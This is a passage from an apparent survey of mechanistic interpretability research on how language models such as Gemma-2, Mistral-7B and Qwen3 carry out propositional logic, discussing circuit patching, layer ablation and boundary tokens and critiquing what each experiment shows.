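The patches above test one component at a time. To test the whole circuit, Hong and colleagues ran the prompt that asks about E. They fixed the output of every head outside the circuit to its output on the prompt that asks about C, so only the circuit's heads could respond to the new question. They then divided Δ, the preference for D over A, by its value in a normal run on the new prompt.

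| Heads free to respond | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Whole circuit | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| All except rule-locating | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| All except rule-moving | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| All except fact-processing | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| All except decision | −1.11 | −0.89 |

In Gemma-2-9B, 13 of 672 heads therefore recover 94% of the normal logit difference. Mistral-7B needs 14 heads for 98%.

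The test can give negative values because the final colon is the same token in both prompts, and the new question can influence it only through attention. With every head fixed, the model repeats its original computation at the colon and favours A about as strongly as it would normally favour D. A value of −1 therefore means that the preference has not shifted, and 0 means that the model favours neither answer. Values slightly below −1 mean that the remaining heads pushed the model a little further towards the old answer.

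Hong and colleagues describe the effect as almost trivial when any family of heads is missing. That is true of the rule-locating and decision heads, but without the fact-processing heads in Gemma-2-9B, the value still rises from −1 to 0.17, about 60% of the way to the full circuit's 0.94. The choice of answers may explain this. D is the only premise of its rule, so a model that has found the rule can start the proof with D without checking any fact. The score also compares only A with D, so a circuit that favoured A and the false premise B equally could still do well. The 94% is therefore strong evidence about how the model finds the right rule. The evidence about how it chooses between A and B comes from exchanging their truth values, where individual components had much smaller effects.

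The rest of the model also helps the circuit considerably, because the fixed heads still supply normal encodings of the rules and facts and the MLP layers run freely. The 13 heads can pass on nearly the whole effect of a changed question, but this does not show that they could solve the problem alone. Hong and colleagues call verifying reasoning circuits a major open problem, partly because erasing the early layers' activations could break everything that depends on them.

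### Waiting for the question

A model could work out the consequences of the rules and facts before it reaches the question. In these prompts the rules come before the facts, so the causal mask prevents rule tokens from holding any truth values. But fact tokens can attend to the rules, so by the last fact the model could have worked out that A supports C and D supports E, and stored both results.

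Hong and colleagues find little sign of this and describe the models' reasoning as "lazy", because most of it happens only after the question. The exchange of truth values supports this description. If the model stored finished results among the facts, later heads would have to copy them, and patching the value vectors there should change the answer. In Mistral-7B, patching the key vectors among the facts had a strong effect, but patching the value or query vectors did not. This suggests that the model uses the truth values to select where to attend after the question appears.

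The first experiment, which changed the question, cannot detect any work done before the question because its two prompts are identical up to that point. Exchanging the truth values can detect such work, but if several heads copy the same stored result, patching one set of values would have little effect. The models must do some preparation in any case. In "A is true", the letter comes before its value, so the model has to combine the two at a later token before a head can find the true fact. The circuit in Mistral-7B starts at layer 9, and Hong and colleagues note that earlier layers may already have processed the rules and facts substantially. Even so, the models appear to postpone the inference itself.

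After writing that A is true, the model has to cite the rule, and it seems to search for the rule again rather than retain it from the first search. In both Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the rule-locating and decision heads become active again at this step. In Gemma-2-9B, the rule-locating heads now influence the answer from both the letter in the question and the first letter of the proof.

### More parallel paths in Gemma-2-27B

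Most heads in the Gemma-2-27B circuit attend to the same kinds of tokens as those in the 9B model. One difference is that some fact-processing heads in the 27B model have a strong direct effect on the output logits that does not pass through the decision heads. The larger model therefore seems to do more of the final selection in parallel, while the smaller one depends more on processing the facts first and then deciding.

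Hong and colleagues also varied the operator, changing "or" to "and" in the relevant rule, with A true and B false. This changes the correct first token from A to B, because a false premise prevents an "and" rule from establishing its conclusion. Many of the heads that responded were moving or decision heads, but two heads in layer 23 attended to both the relevant rule and its "and" or "or". These two also had the strongest direct effects on the decision heads. Two earlier heads, in layers 20 and 22, also attended to the operator and probably send information to the layer 23 heads.

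The smaller models may still have such heads, since the experiments on Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B changed the question, the order of the rules or the truth values, none of which affects the operator. The analysis of Gemma-2-27B was also less thorough because of limited computing resources. Heads with similar attention patterns in the three models may not perform the same function, and Hong and colleagues point out that no rigorous measure of similarity between circuits exists.

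### Solved examples and a single problem form

The solved examples may shape the circuit, since they show the model the form of the proof and how to start it. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel studied how the number of examples affects a different task, in which models infer an abstract rule. The causal contribution of individual heads grew up to eightfold between one example and ten. The circuit was detectable well before the models became accurate, and copying activations from prompts with more examples into prompts with none raised accuracy from 1% to 56%. If implication problems behave similarly, the heads in Mistral and Gemma could also be present without examples in the prompt, but with weaker effects.

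All the problems have two rules and three facts, and the proof always starts with a letter. Choosing a letter differs from producing "True" or "False" because the model can copy the letter from the prompt. The decision heads are well suited to copying, since they attend to the token the model has to write. The model might use a different final step for a problem that asks only for a truth value, even if it locates the expression and the facts in a similar way.

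### A syllogism solved by elimination

In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) found a very different mechanism in GPT-2 Medium, an older OpenAI model with 384 attention heads. The model's main task was to complete "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" with C. They counted an answer as correct if the model gave C a higher probability than B.

Some heads in the middle layers favour B, because "A are" was followed by B earlier in the prompt. Four heads in layers 5 to 7 detect that B has occurred twice. At the position of C, head 10 in layer 11 attends to the second B and adds a signal that lowers the score of B. Later heads carry this signal and information about C to the end of the prompt. Of the nine heads that bring information about the letters there, four favour C and five favour B. The model can thus arrive at C by ruling out the repeated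 letter, without following the link from A through B to C.

Kim and colleagues tested the circuit by replacing the outputs of all heads outside it with averages. The circuit's heads alone restored the model's full performance on problems with letters. This test is stricter than the one Hong and colleagues used, in which the other heads kept their normal outputs from the original prompt. On problems with real words, the circuit was still necessary, but it was sufficient only when the premises were true, and not when they were false, as in "All people are blond". Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to other heads that bring in knowledge of the world.

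The circuit was both necessary and sufficient for five of the fifteen types of syllogism they tested, including all four on which the model was at least 60% accurate. The model's accuracy on those four ranged from 67% to 84%, compared with 50% for guessing between two letters. It was 43% on the fifth and below 10% on three other types, so the mechanism is far from a general method for syllogisms. The pattern was similar in Pythia-410M, Pythia-1B and Llama-3.2-1B. In two small models from Qwen2.5, an earlier generation of the family that Chen and colleagues studied, the suppression happens at the last token of the prompt instead.

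## Layer phases: evidence from ablating parts of the prompt

The circuit studies of Mistral, Gemma and GPT-2 follow the effect of a small change in the prompt through individual heads. Chen and colleagues test their claim of staged computation at a coarser scale, ablating one layer at a time across the facts, the expression or the query. This gives a curve for each part of the prompt.

### Averaging out one layer's contribution

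Suppose the prompt has T tokens, and let o(l, t) be what the MLP or the attention heads add in layer l at position t. At every position in the chosen block, the ablation replaces this output with

ō(l) = [o(l, 1) + o(l, 2) + … + o(l, T)] / T

Every position in the block now receives the same vector, so the layer can no longer add different vectors to the values of A and B.

The ablation does not affect the three blocks equally. In "A is True, B is False, (¬A or ¬B) is", the facts take up seven of the sixteen tokens, the expression seven and the query one. The fact positions therefore supply 7/16 of the average that replaces their outputs, while the query supplies only 1/16 of the average that replaces its output. The closing instruction in the revised dataset lowers these shares, because its tokens enter the average too. The average also brings outputs from the fact positions directly to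 the query, which normally receives information from them only through attention. For these reasons, the layer at which a block's curve peaks is more informative than its height relative to the other curves.

Only attention moves information between positions, so ablating the attention outputs at a block of the prompt shows in which layers the information arriving there matters. Ablating the MLP outputs shows in which layers the processing within each of the block's positions matters.

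The effects of the two ablations are not necessarily additive. Within a layer, attention runs first and its output feeds into the MLP, so removing the attention output also changes what the MLP computes, while removing the MLP output leaves that layer's attention output intact. If the MLP in some layer only processes that layer's attention output, removing either output could do as much damage as removing both.

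### The three phases in Qwen3

The first version of the study, which set MLP outputs to zero, gives the clearest layer numbers. On one-hop problems in the 36-layer Qwen3-8B, the effect of the facts was largest in layers 0 to 8 and declined substantially after layer 16. The expression had the most influence in layers 10 to 16. The effect of the query token "is" peaked late, at layers 24, 30 and 33, but also at layer 13, in the middle of the expression phase. Chen and colleagues note that the exact boundaries vary with the method. They found the same sequence in Qwen3-14B on both one-hop and two-hop problems, with the query most important in the middle-to-late layers.

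For the 14B model, that version reports the absolute size of the change relative to the original logit difference. A layer therefore gets the same score whether removing it raises or lowers the model's confidence in the right answer by a given amount. The curves show where the answer is sensitive to a block, which may not be where the block helps.

The revised study finds the same sequence but with more overlap between phases. Early layers matter for all three blocks, so each phase marks only the layers where a block matters most. In two-hop problems, the later phases spread over more layers.

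Some of the overlap probably has nothing to do with logic. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) found in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* that models tolerate skipping middle layers much better than skipping layers at the beginning or end of the network. Damaging an early layer is likely to hurt performance on almost any task. A high facts curve in layers 0 to 8 is therefore weaker evidence for a fact phase than a difference between the facts and expression curves in those layers.

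The size of the outputs may also matter, because removing a larger vector tends to change more. In all eleven models that Lad and colleagues measured, the MLP outputs grew with depth and were largest in the final layers. This might contribute to the query's peak at layer 33. It is a less convincing explanation for the peak at layer 24, because the effect depends on the outputs' size relative to the residual stream, which also grows. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that this ratio dropped sharply around the middle of Llama 3.1 70B and rose again only in the last few layers.

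### Putting the expression first

Chen and colleagues find that the phases keep their order when the expression is placed before the facts in the prompt. The facts phase comes one or two layers later than in facts-first prompts and the other two phases come earlier, so the sequence fits into a narrower band of layers. The first two phases would have swapped if the layers simply followed the order of the text, so Chen and colleagues conclude that the staging is "model-internal" and does not come from the layout of the prompt.

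The result rules out a simple left-to-right account, but the model may compute different things in the two prompt orders even though the phases follow the same sequence. In a fact-first prompt, the expression's tokens can attend to the facts, so the middle phase might include working out whether "¬A or ¬B" is true. In an expression-first prompt, the causal mask stops those tokens from attending to the facts, so the layers can only use them to prepare a description of the formula for later tokens to read. The expression phase still follows the fact phase in this layout, so evaluating the expression at its own tokens cannot be the general reason for the order of the phases.

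The small shifts between the two layouts match the expected effect of the mask. Processing could finish sooner at expression tokens that cannot attend to the facts, because there is less to compute, and later at fact tokens that can attend to the expression, because there is more. The shifts may have other causes, especially since the two layouts also use different pools of correctly answered problems, but they suggest that the schedule depends partly on what each token can attend to.

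Alternatively, the expression may come second because it is harder to encode. "A is True" requires one link between a letter and a value, whereas "(¬A or ¬B)" requires attaching two negations to the right letters and joining them with "or". Prompts with complicated facts and a simple expression, such as "A is not not True, B is not False, A or B is", would test this. If the effect of ablating the expression then peaked in earlier layers than the effect of ablating the facts, the phases would reflect the complexity of the text rather than its role in the argument.

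### How much any transformer would show

Part of the ordering arises because the answer is read from the final position after the last layer (layer 35 in Qwen3-8B). Ablating layer 35's output at a fact or expression token has exactly zero effect on the answer, because no later layer can carry that output to the final position. Layer 34's output there can affect the answer only if a head in layer 35 reads it. At the final position, every layer's output feeds directly into the answer. So on any task, the curves for earlier tokens must fall to zero by the last layer, but the curve for the final token need not.

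In the first version's printed prompts, "is" is the final token, so its importance in late layers is partly due to its position. The revised prompts continue with the instruction to answer in one word. If the query block ends at "is", its curve must also reach zero at layer 35, and a strong effect at layer 30 would show that information still moves from the block to some later token. If the block extends to the last token, its importance in late layers is still partly due to its position.

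Experiments on other tasks suggest that the earlier curves usually fall around the middle of the network, although the architecture does not determine how soon they fall. Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer at all positions up to a chosen point in the text and measured the effect on the positions after that point. They used Llama 3.1 70B and ten problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network barely affected later positions, unless it was one of a few layers near the top. They conclude that the second half mainly refines the prediction for the current token.

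In the first version of Chen and colleagues' study, the expression phase ends at layer 16 of Qwen3-8B, and the effect of the facts also declines after that layer. Layer 16 is close to the model's midpoint, layer 18, so much of the shift from earlier blocks to the query could be the normal behaviour of a pretrained model on any text.

Late processing at the answer position is also common when a model chooses from a fixed set of answers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) studied four such tasks, including multiple-choice questions and judging whether a text is positive or negative. The study used a trained decoder to turn each layer's vector at the answer position into a ranking of possible next tokens. The valid answers usually reached the top of the ranking within the first half of the network, and the model settled on one of them in the second half.

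To test this causally, Gupta and colleagues copied the vector at the answer position from a sentiment prompt into a multiple-choice prompt at the same layer. In Pythia-6.9B, the model still answered with one of the letters A to D when they copied the vector in early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied it in layers after the transition. The other models gave similar results.

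A logic prompt that allows only "True" or "False" has the same form, so a late query phase would be likely even if the task involved no logic. Using the probability difference as the measure also makes a late phase more likely to appear, because it can miss early layers that raise both words above the rest of the vocabulary but detects the later choice between them.

The architecture and these general tendencies do not explain the order within the first half, with the facts in layers 0 to 8 and the expression in layers 10 to 16. Csordás and colleagues found no such order in an arithmetic problem given to Llama 3.1 8B. They replaced the entire residual stream vector at one token with an uninformative average, one layer at a time. All the tokens, including those needed only for later steps, were about equally important until the middle of the network. This test shows how long the model reads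 from a token, whereas block ablation shows how long the layers continue to make useful changes to it. The two results are compatible, because layer 8 could finish encoding a fact that later tokens go on reading until layer 16.

### Separating logic from general processing

An older study shows how to subtract what the architecture provides for free. Hou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, tried to recover the steps of a solution from attention patterns. In one task, GPT-2 had to find the k-th smallest of sixteen numbers. A simple classifier used the attention from the last token to predict which numbers the solution needed and where each belonged in it. Hou and colleagues compared its F1 score with the score it achieved on a randomly initialised model:

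probing score = (F1 trained − F1 random) / (1 − F1 random)

A score of 0 means training has added nothing the classifier can use. When the task was to find the second-smallest number, ordinary GPT-2 scored 6% on finding the relevant numbers and 21% on placing them, compared with 94% and 98% after fine-tuning on the task. The fine-tuned model's lower layers attended to the k smallest numbers and its upper layers to the answer. Hou and colleagues also found that LLaMA-7B identified the useful statements in its lowest layers before carrying out the later steps.

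A random model cannot serve quite the same purpose in block ablation, because it has no tendency to favour the correct answer that an ablation could weaken. It could still provide a baseline for how far each ablation moves the final vector, regardless of the answer.

Testing a trained model on a matched task without logic would be more informative. For example, the prompt "A is True, B is False, the value of B is" has the same facts and possible answers but replaces the expression with "the value of B". The model needs this phrase to choose the right fact but does not have to combine any truth values. If the phrase also mattered most in layers 10 to 16, the middle phase would probably handle instructions of any kind. If only expressions with operators peaked in importance there, the case for a phase devoted to logic would be much stronger.

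### Stages in other tasks

Several studies outside propositional logic also find that different steps occur at different depths. Pan and colleagues, whose survey shares an author with the PropLogic-MI study, interpret these studies as evidence of a staged internal process.

*Internal Chain-of-Thought* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest test among these studies. Yang and colleagues gave four models fifteen two-step tasks. In one, the model saw five examples of words paired with their capitalised antonyms and had to turn "fast" into "Slow". They then blocked attention to the examples from a chosen layer onwards. Blocking it from the first layer left the model unable to tell what the task was. Blocking it from a middle layer often produced the result of a single step, such as "slow", and blocking it from a later layer produced the full answer, "Slow". Across tasks, accuracy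 on the single step fell as accuracy on the full answer rose, and the two curves crossed.

Blocking access to information from a layer onwards can reveal a dependence that ablating a single layer misses. If layers 12 and 15 can both extract the same information, removing either one may have little effect, but blocking access from layer 12 onwards stops both from extracting it. The method therefore shows by which layer the model has extracted the information it uses, even when several layers could extract it. Blocking attention to the expression in a logic prompt in the same way would show after which layer the model no longer depends on later tokens attending to it.

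Yang and colleagues also decoded the vector at the final position after each layer, without blocking anything. The intermediate answer was strongest in the middle layers, and the final answer overtook it a few layers later. They chose pairs of clearly different steps, such as recalling a fact and changing its format, and they acknowledge that more similar steps might be harder to separate. On 69 realistic prompts with several instructions each, Qwen2.5-7B picked up requirements about output format mostly between layers 17 and 20, and those about tone and content more gradually.

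This seems to contradict Csordás and colleagues, who found no sign that harder problems use deeper layers. Their depth score, the average layer number weighted by how strongly each layer affects later positions, did not rise with the number of hops in a question or the difficulty of a mathematics problem. But because the score counts only effects on later positions, it leaves out steps that take place entirely at the current position, where Yang and colleagues saw the final answer replace the intermediate one.

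The same difference may explain why Chen and colleagues' later phases broaden in two-hop problems. Extra computation at the query would lengthen the query phase without raising this kind of depth score. But two-hop prompts also contain a second expression and more text, so the broadening alone does not show that the model derives the intermediate value first.

Evidence for a general division between early recall and late reasoning is much weaker. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues, 2025) reports such a division, but tested it with 60 prompts on one model, Qwen2.5-7B. The layers that consistently favoured reasoning were 1, 2 and 18, while those that favoured recall included 17, 19 and 25. Disabling the components linked to recall reduced recall by 15% and reasoning by only 2%, and disabling those linked to reasoning had roughly the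 opposite effect. These results suggest that recall and reasoning rely on partly different components, but they don't show that one comes before the other.

### Facts first or rule first

The phases in Qwen3 appear to conflict with the circuit in *A Implies B*, where Gemma-2-9B locates the relevant rule before the relevant fact. The order of the prompts does not explain the conflict. The rules come before the facts in Gemma's implication problems, but Chen and colleagues found an early facts phase in Qwen3 even when the expression came first.

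The two experiments measure different events. An attention head writes its output at the position where it acts, not at the position it reads. When head (26,12) in Gemma acts at the final colon and reads "A is true", it writes the result into the colon's vector. If Qwen3 has a similar head at the query, block ablation counts its output towards the query phase, even though the information came from a fact. The facts curve declines after layer 16, but it includes only what each layer adds at the fact tokens, so heads at the query may still read those tokens in layer 30.

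Both orders can therefore occur in the same model. In the implication problems, the heads at the end of the prompt have to locate the rule first, because the fact needed depends on which rule the question concerns. The one-hop prompts in PropLogic-MI contain no competing rule, so a model could process the facts and the expression in either order or at the same time.

The two studies also differ on the MLP layers. In Gemma-2-9B, most MLP layers scored below 0.1 when only the question changed, as would be expected if they encoded the facts the same way for every question. In Qwen3, however, removing early MLP outputs at the facts had a large effect.

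## Boundary tokens: evidence from patching single positions

Block ablation shows which layers still make useful changes to a part of the prompt, but not which token holds the result or where later layers read it. To find out, Chen and colleagues patched the residual stream one layer and one position at a time. They conclude that information collects at boundary tokens, which close or anchor a segment of the prompt.

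### How to read a patching grid

Suppose the two prompts differ only in the value of B, and the experimenter restores the clean vector at the position of that value just before layer 15. Heads in layers 0 to 14 may already have copied the corrupted value to other positions. The patch leaves those copies in place, so it can change the answer only through what layer 15 and later layers read from the patched position. If the effect is weak, later layers no longer depend much on reading the value of B from that position, although the vector there may still contain it.

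Some entries are determined in advance by the input, the causal mask and the fact that the model produces its answer at the final position. For the prompt "A is True, B is False, (¬A or ¬B) is", with only the value of B changed, the entries are as follows.

| Position patched | Before layer 0 | Between layers | After the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 (everything before the value of B) | No effect | No effect | No effect |
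| 6 (value of B) | Full restoration | Depends on the model | No effect |
| 7–14 (comma and expression) | No effect | Depends on the model | No effect |
| 15 (final "is") | No effect | Depends on the model | Full restoration |

Of the 576 entries in the grid for Qwen3-8B, 226 would be the same in any transformer. Every such grid must also show the effect leaving position 6 and ending at position 15, so we can learn about the model only from the effect's route and timing.

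### The De Morgan example

The first version of the study works through this prompt in Qwen3, with B as the changed fact. Patching has its strongest effect at the value of B in early layers, then at the closing bracket, and finally at "is".

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with A as the changed fact and reported effects at the truth values of both A and B, at the bracket and at "is". The value of B is the same in both prompts, so the vector at that position can differ only if attention has moved information about A into it.

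The map scales effects within each layer, so it shows which position matters most in a layer but not how much of the answer patching it restores. For example, the bracket could have the largest effect in layer 18 but restore only a small part of the difference.

In a further test, Chen and colleagues started from the clean prompt, with A True and B False, and changed B, A or both. When both facts changed, the effects at the two truth values were roughly the sum of those from changing each fact alone. They take this as a sign that early layers process the facts along largely independent paths. At the final "is", the average shift in the logit difference over the late layers was 2.0 when B changed, 0.8 when A changed and 2.5 when both changed.

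But the correct answer reverses only when B alone changes. Once A is False, "not A" is True, and the whole expression is True whatever B is. The largest shift in the logit difference occurred when both facts changed, even though the correct answer stayed the same. If the logit difference followed only the truth of the expression, the shift would be large when B alone changed and zero in the other two cases. The shifts are averages of absolute values, so they do not show whether support for "True" rose or fell. The near-additive pattern is therefore weak evidence for independent paths, and it comes from a single prompt.

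### Results by token category

Chen and colleagues sort tokens by role so that they can combine results from prompts of different lengths. The examples below come from the prompt "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is".

| Category | Tokens in the example |
|---|---|
| Fact value | "True" and "False" in the facts |
| Last expression token | The closing bracket |
| Query token | The final "is" |
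| Variable reference | "A" and "B" inside the expression |
| Operator | Each "¬", and "or" |

The remaining tokens form a category of their own, and two-hop prompts have extra categories for the derived variable.

In the revised study, fact values have the largest effect in the early layers of Qwen3-8B, the last expression token in the middle layers and the query token in the late layers. Variable references, operators and other tokens have effects close to zero. Chen and colleagues find the same sequence in two-hop problems and in all four models, although the strength and timing of the effects differ. Qwen3 has the strongest effects at the facts, Llama-3.1-8B shifts to the query token earliest, and Mistral-7B falls between them. Some effect also remains at the fact positions in late layers, which is the basis for the separate claim of fact retrospection.

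The heights of these curves are hard to compare because each curve is an average over all the tokens in a category. When only the value of B changes, the vector at the value of A is identical in both runs, so patching it has no effect. The average for fact values is therefore half the effect at B, and in a problem with three facts it can be as little as a third. The query token is the only token in its category, so averaging does not reduce its effect. In the first version's prompts, which end at "is", a late query peak twice as high as the early fact peak could come from the averaging alone.

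The averaging may also contribute to the weaker effects that the first version reports for two-hop problems, which usually state more facts. Chen and colleagues suggest instead that longer reasoning spreads the causal effects over more of the network. That does not easily explain a weaker effect at the final "is" in the last layers, because patching there restores nearly the whole difference between the two runs, however widely the earlier computation was spread. The effect there is more likely smaller because the model's outputs for the clean and corrupted prompts already differed less before patching. Dividing each effect by the difference between those outputs, as Hong and colleagues did for implication problems, would make the one-hop and two-hop results comparable.

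Both versions of the study also set the limits of the layer groups by hand. The first version defines early as layers 0 to 13, middle as 14 to 23 and late as 24 to 35 for both Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, which would leave out the last four layers of Qwen3-14B. The revision uses different limits for Llama. "Early" can therefore refer to different depths in different models, and moving a limit by a few layers could change which category leads in a group. The revision also plots each layer separately, and those curves do not depend on the limits.

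The middle group starts later than the expression phase in the ablation results, which ran from layer 10 to layer 16. The two results are compatible because later layers can still read the expression after useful changes to it have ended.

### What the causal mask guarantees

Within an expression, only the last token can attend to all the others, so the model can work out the value of the whole expression only there or at a later token. Any model that evaluates expressions as it reads them should therefore collect some information at the last token.

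However, the mask also allows the model to evaluate the expression at positions other than the closing bracket. In "(¬A or ¬B)", the letter B just before the bracket can already attend to both facts, both negations and the "or". In the longer prompt with C, the full stop and the second C come after the bracket and can attend to the complete expression. The model could also leave the expression unevaluated until "is". An effect that peaks at the bracket, as in the De Morgan example, therefore reflects something about Qwen3 and not only the mask. The category averages are less informative because they combine the neighbouring tokens with many others that have no effect.

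Some expressions, such as "A and B", end with a letter instead of a bracket. A strong effect at that letter might mean only that the model has looked up the value of B, without combining it with A. Separate results for expressions with and without a closing bracket would help distinguish a summary of the expression from a lookup of its last variable.

Prompts that put the expression first cannot support the claim about the expression, because patching tokens that come before the facts has no effect. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, but fact values and the query token still dominate in these prompts, and they take this as confirmation that information also converges at boundary tokens in this order.

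The query token's late effect adds little evidence, even if this token comes after the facts, as the measurements require. In any transformer, the effect must start at the changed truth value and reach the end of the prompt, and the informative step between those positions is missing. However the model uses the expression with the prompt in this order, it must carry the flipped fact to the answer some other way.

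### Label words in classification prompts

Evidence that models store summaries at particular tokens is older than the work on logic. *Label Words are Anchors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) studied prompts that show a model a few labelled texts, such as film reviews marked "Positive" or "Negative", and then ask it to label a new one. The paper proposed that in shallow layers each label word collects information about the text before it, and that deep layers use this information to choose an answer.

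To test the first part, they stopped label words from attending to any earlier token. In GPT2-XL and GPT-J, doing this in the first five layers changed the models' answers substantially. Blocking attention in the last five layers had almost no effect, and neither did isolating random other words. The architecture partly explains the weak effect in the last layers, because information that reaches a label word so late has few layers left to influence the answer. The comparison with random words is better evidence that label words have a special role.

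The evidence for the second part is correlational. In deep layers, the final position's attention to each label word predicted the model's answer with a score of nearly 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) tested both parts by patching Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They used invented labels, such as "foo" and "bar", that the models could not have learned in training. They measured the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label, in nats (natural-log units).

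Gao and Gao first swapped the two labels throughout the prompt. Copying the key and value vectors at the label tokens from the altered prompt, at every layer, reproduced the whole change of 7.18 nats in Qwen. They point out that this would happen in any transformer, because the prompts differ only at those tokens. The informative test was to copy only the value vectors in layers 21 to 29. This still reproduced 86% of the change, so the model reads the label's identity in those layers.

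The second experiment kept the labels and replaced one sentence with one of the opposite class, for example a compliment with a complaint. This reduced the measure by 2.87 nats. Copying only the label tokens' key vectors in layers 21 to 29 reproduced 2.35 nats of this drop. The changed sentence comes before its label, so the label token must have received the sentence's class through attention. Replacing the sentence with another of the same class and length changed the measure by only 0.08 nats, which suggests that the answer depends on the stored class and not on the exact wording.

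In Llama, the label tokens carried the information about the sentence mainly in the middle layers. Copying their keys and values in layers 7 to 13 reproduced 0.15 nats of a 0.23-nat change, and copying them in layers 14 to 20 reproduced the same amount. Copying them in the first and last groups of layers reproduced only 0.02 and 0.04 nats, respectively.

These results are the closest parallel to the boundary-token claim, since a token that ends a segment holds a compact summary of it, which later layers use. The sentence's class acts mainly through the keys, so it determines which label later heads attend to, while the values supply the label they copy. Chen and colleagues' patches cannot separate these two roles, because replacing the entire residual stream vector at a closing bracket changes its keys and values together. Later heads might copy the expression's truth value from the bracket,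 or they might only use its contents to find the relevant position.

### Punctuation and line breaks

Punctuation marks have little meaning of their own, so they are a cleaner test of whether tokens store information about earlier text than labels or truth values are. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder to reconstruct the preceding text from the vectors at a single token. Across models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, reconstruction worked best from punctuation and determiners such as "the", and much worse from nouns.

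They also deleted punctuation from the input of four models. Accuracy fell by 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and by 2.9 to 5.1 points on BABILong, which hides relevant facts in long passages. Deleting a comma removes a possible storage position but also makes the text harder to parse. The reconstruction results show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

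Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, intervened on activations in a task closer to propositional logic. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on RuleTaker, a dataset of short facts and rules followed by a question. A typical prompt is "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They set the residual stream to zero at one layer at a time, either at all full stops and question marks or at all other tokens.

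In five of GPT-2's twelve layers, the punctuation was both necessary and sufficient for accurate answers. This was true of only one layer in DeepSeek and none in Gemma. The GPT-2 result is less striking than it looks, because the question mark ends the prompt. In the last five layers, the question mark was necessary and sufficient on its own, which is expected if the model gives its answer directly after it.

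The full stops in the middle of the prompt provide a better test. Chauhan and colleagues replaced the vector at the first full stop with one from a prompt that stated a different fact, then asked about that fact. In DeepSeek, the share of answers that matched the new fact was about 20% in the first layers, rose to about 60% at layer 4 and fell back to 20%. The share also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, but the replacement had little effect in Gemma. A full stop can therefore hold a usable summary of the sentence before it, but not every model uses one.

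Qwen3 doesn't seem to use the comma after a fact in this way. In the De Morgan example, the effect moves from the truth value to the bracket without passing through the comma, although Chen and colleagues find heads that attend to commas. The truth value is the last word of the fact and can attend to the letter before it, so the model may not need another storage position.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) provides the clearest case of information being present at a boundary but not used there. Ma and Rui gave models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families the first line of a rhyming couplet and had them write the second. In the largest model of each family, a linear probe predicted the coming rhyme much better from the line break than from the tokens after it.

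In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the vector at the line break with one from a prompt with a different rhyme produced the new rhyme in up to 63% of completions, with the peak at layer 33. From around layer 30, the model had largely stopped reading the rhyme from the last word of the first line. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the line break had almost no effect at any layer, while patching the last word remained effective throughout.

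A rhyme depends on a single word, which the model can attend to when needed. The value of an expression depends on several tokens, so combining them at one position is more useful. Qwen3 could therefore store information at closing brackets and still ignore line breaks. But the result does show that Qwen3 doesn't generally read information from whichever token closes a segment.

Ma and Rui also isolated the route through the line break in Gemma. They ran the original prompt with only the rhyme word's vector replaced and stored the outputs of five attention heads at the line break. They then inserted those outputs into an otherwise unaltered run. This produced the new rhyme in 57% of completions, which was 90% of the effect of replacing the whole vector. The same procedure on a logic prompt could measure how much of a flipped fact's effect reaches "is" through the closing bracket and how much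 reaches it directly.

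## Whether models return to the source facts

When researchers patch Qwen3 one position at a time, most of the effect moves from the truth values to the end of the expression and then to the query token, but some stays at the truth values even in late layers. Chen and colleagues interpret this as fact retrospection, in which the model returns to the stated facts after first encoding them.

"Returning to the facts" covers two claims that need different evidence. The first is that the middle layers retrieve the truth value stated for a variable at the position where that variable appears in the expression, such as the A in "¬A". The second is that late layers continue to read the fact positions after this lookup.

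### What a late patch can prove

If restoring the clean vector at a truth value before layer 24 still moves the answer, attention heads in layer 24 or later must be reading that position. This doesn't show that the model is returning to the fact, because these heads might be reading it for the first time.

Suppose a 36-layer model reads the value of B only once, in layer 26. Restoring the value before layer 26 or any earlier layer would have the full effect, and restoring it later would have none. If the model read the value in layers 12 and 26 and weighted both readings equally, the effect would fall by about half after layer 12 and to zero after layer 26. The steps in the curve of effect by layer, rather than its height in the late layers, therefore show whether the model reads the value once or twice.

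Averaging over a group of layers hides these steps. If there were a single reading, in layer 26, three of the twelve patches in layers 24 to 35 would have the full effect and the other nine would have none, so the late group would average a quarter of the maximum. A "sustained" late effect can therefore come from one reading near the start of the group.

A late patch is even less informative about the middle-layer lookup, because by then the variable already holds a copy of the truth value, which the patch does not change. Evidence for the lookup has to come from the middle layers, where the effect of patching should fall at the truth value as it rises at the variable. Even this pattern would not establish that the answer depends on the lookup, since it could depend on some other copy. Blocking the variable's attention to the truth value would test this directly.

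### The lookup in Qwen3

Chen and colleagues see this exchange most clearly in Qwen3-14B, on two-hop problems with the expression first. The effect falls at the truth values in the middle layers and rises at the variable references, where the dPD peaks at about 0.41. The peak in Qwen3-8B is about 0.15. Both effects are modest, since the largest possible dPD is 2. However, the averages may include references to variables whose facts did not change.

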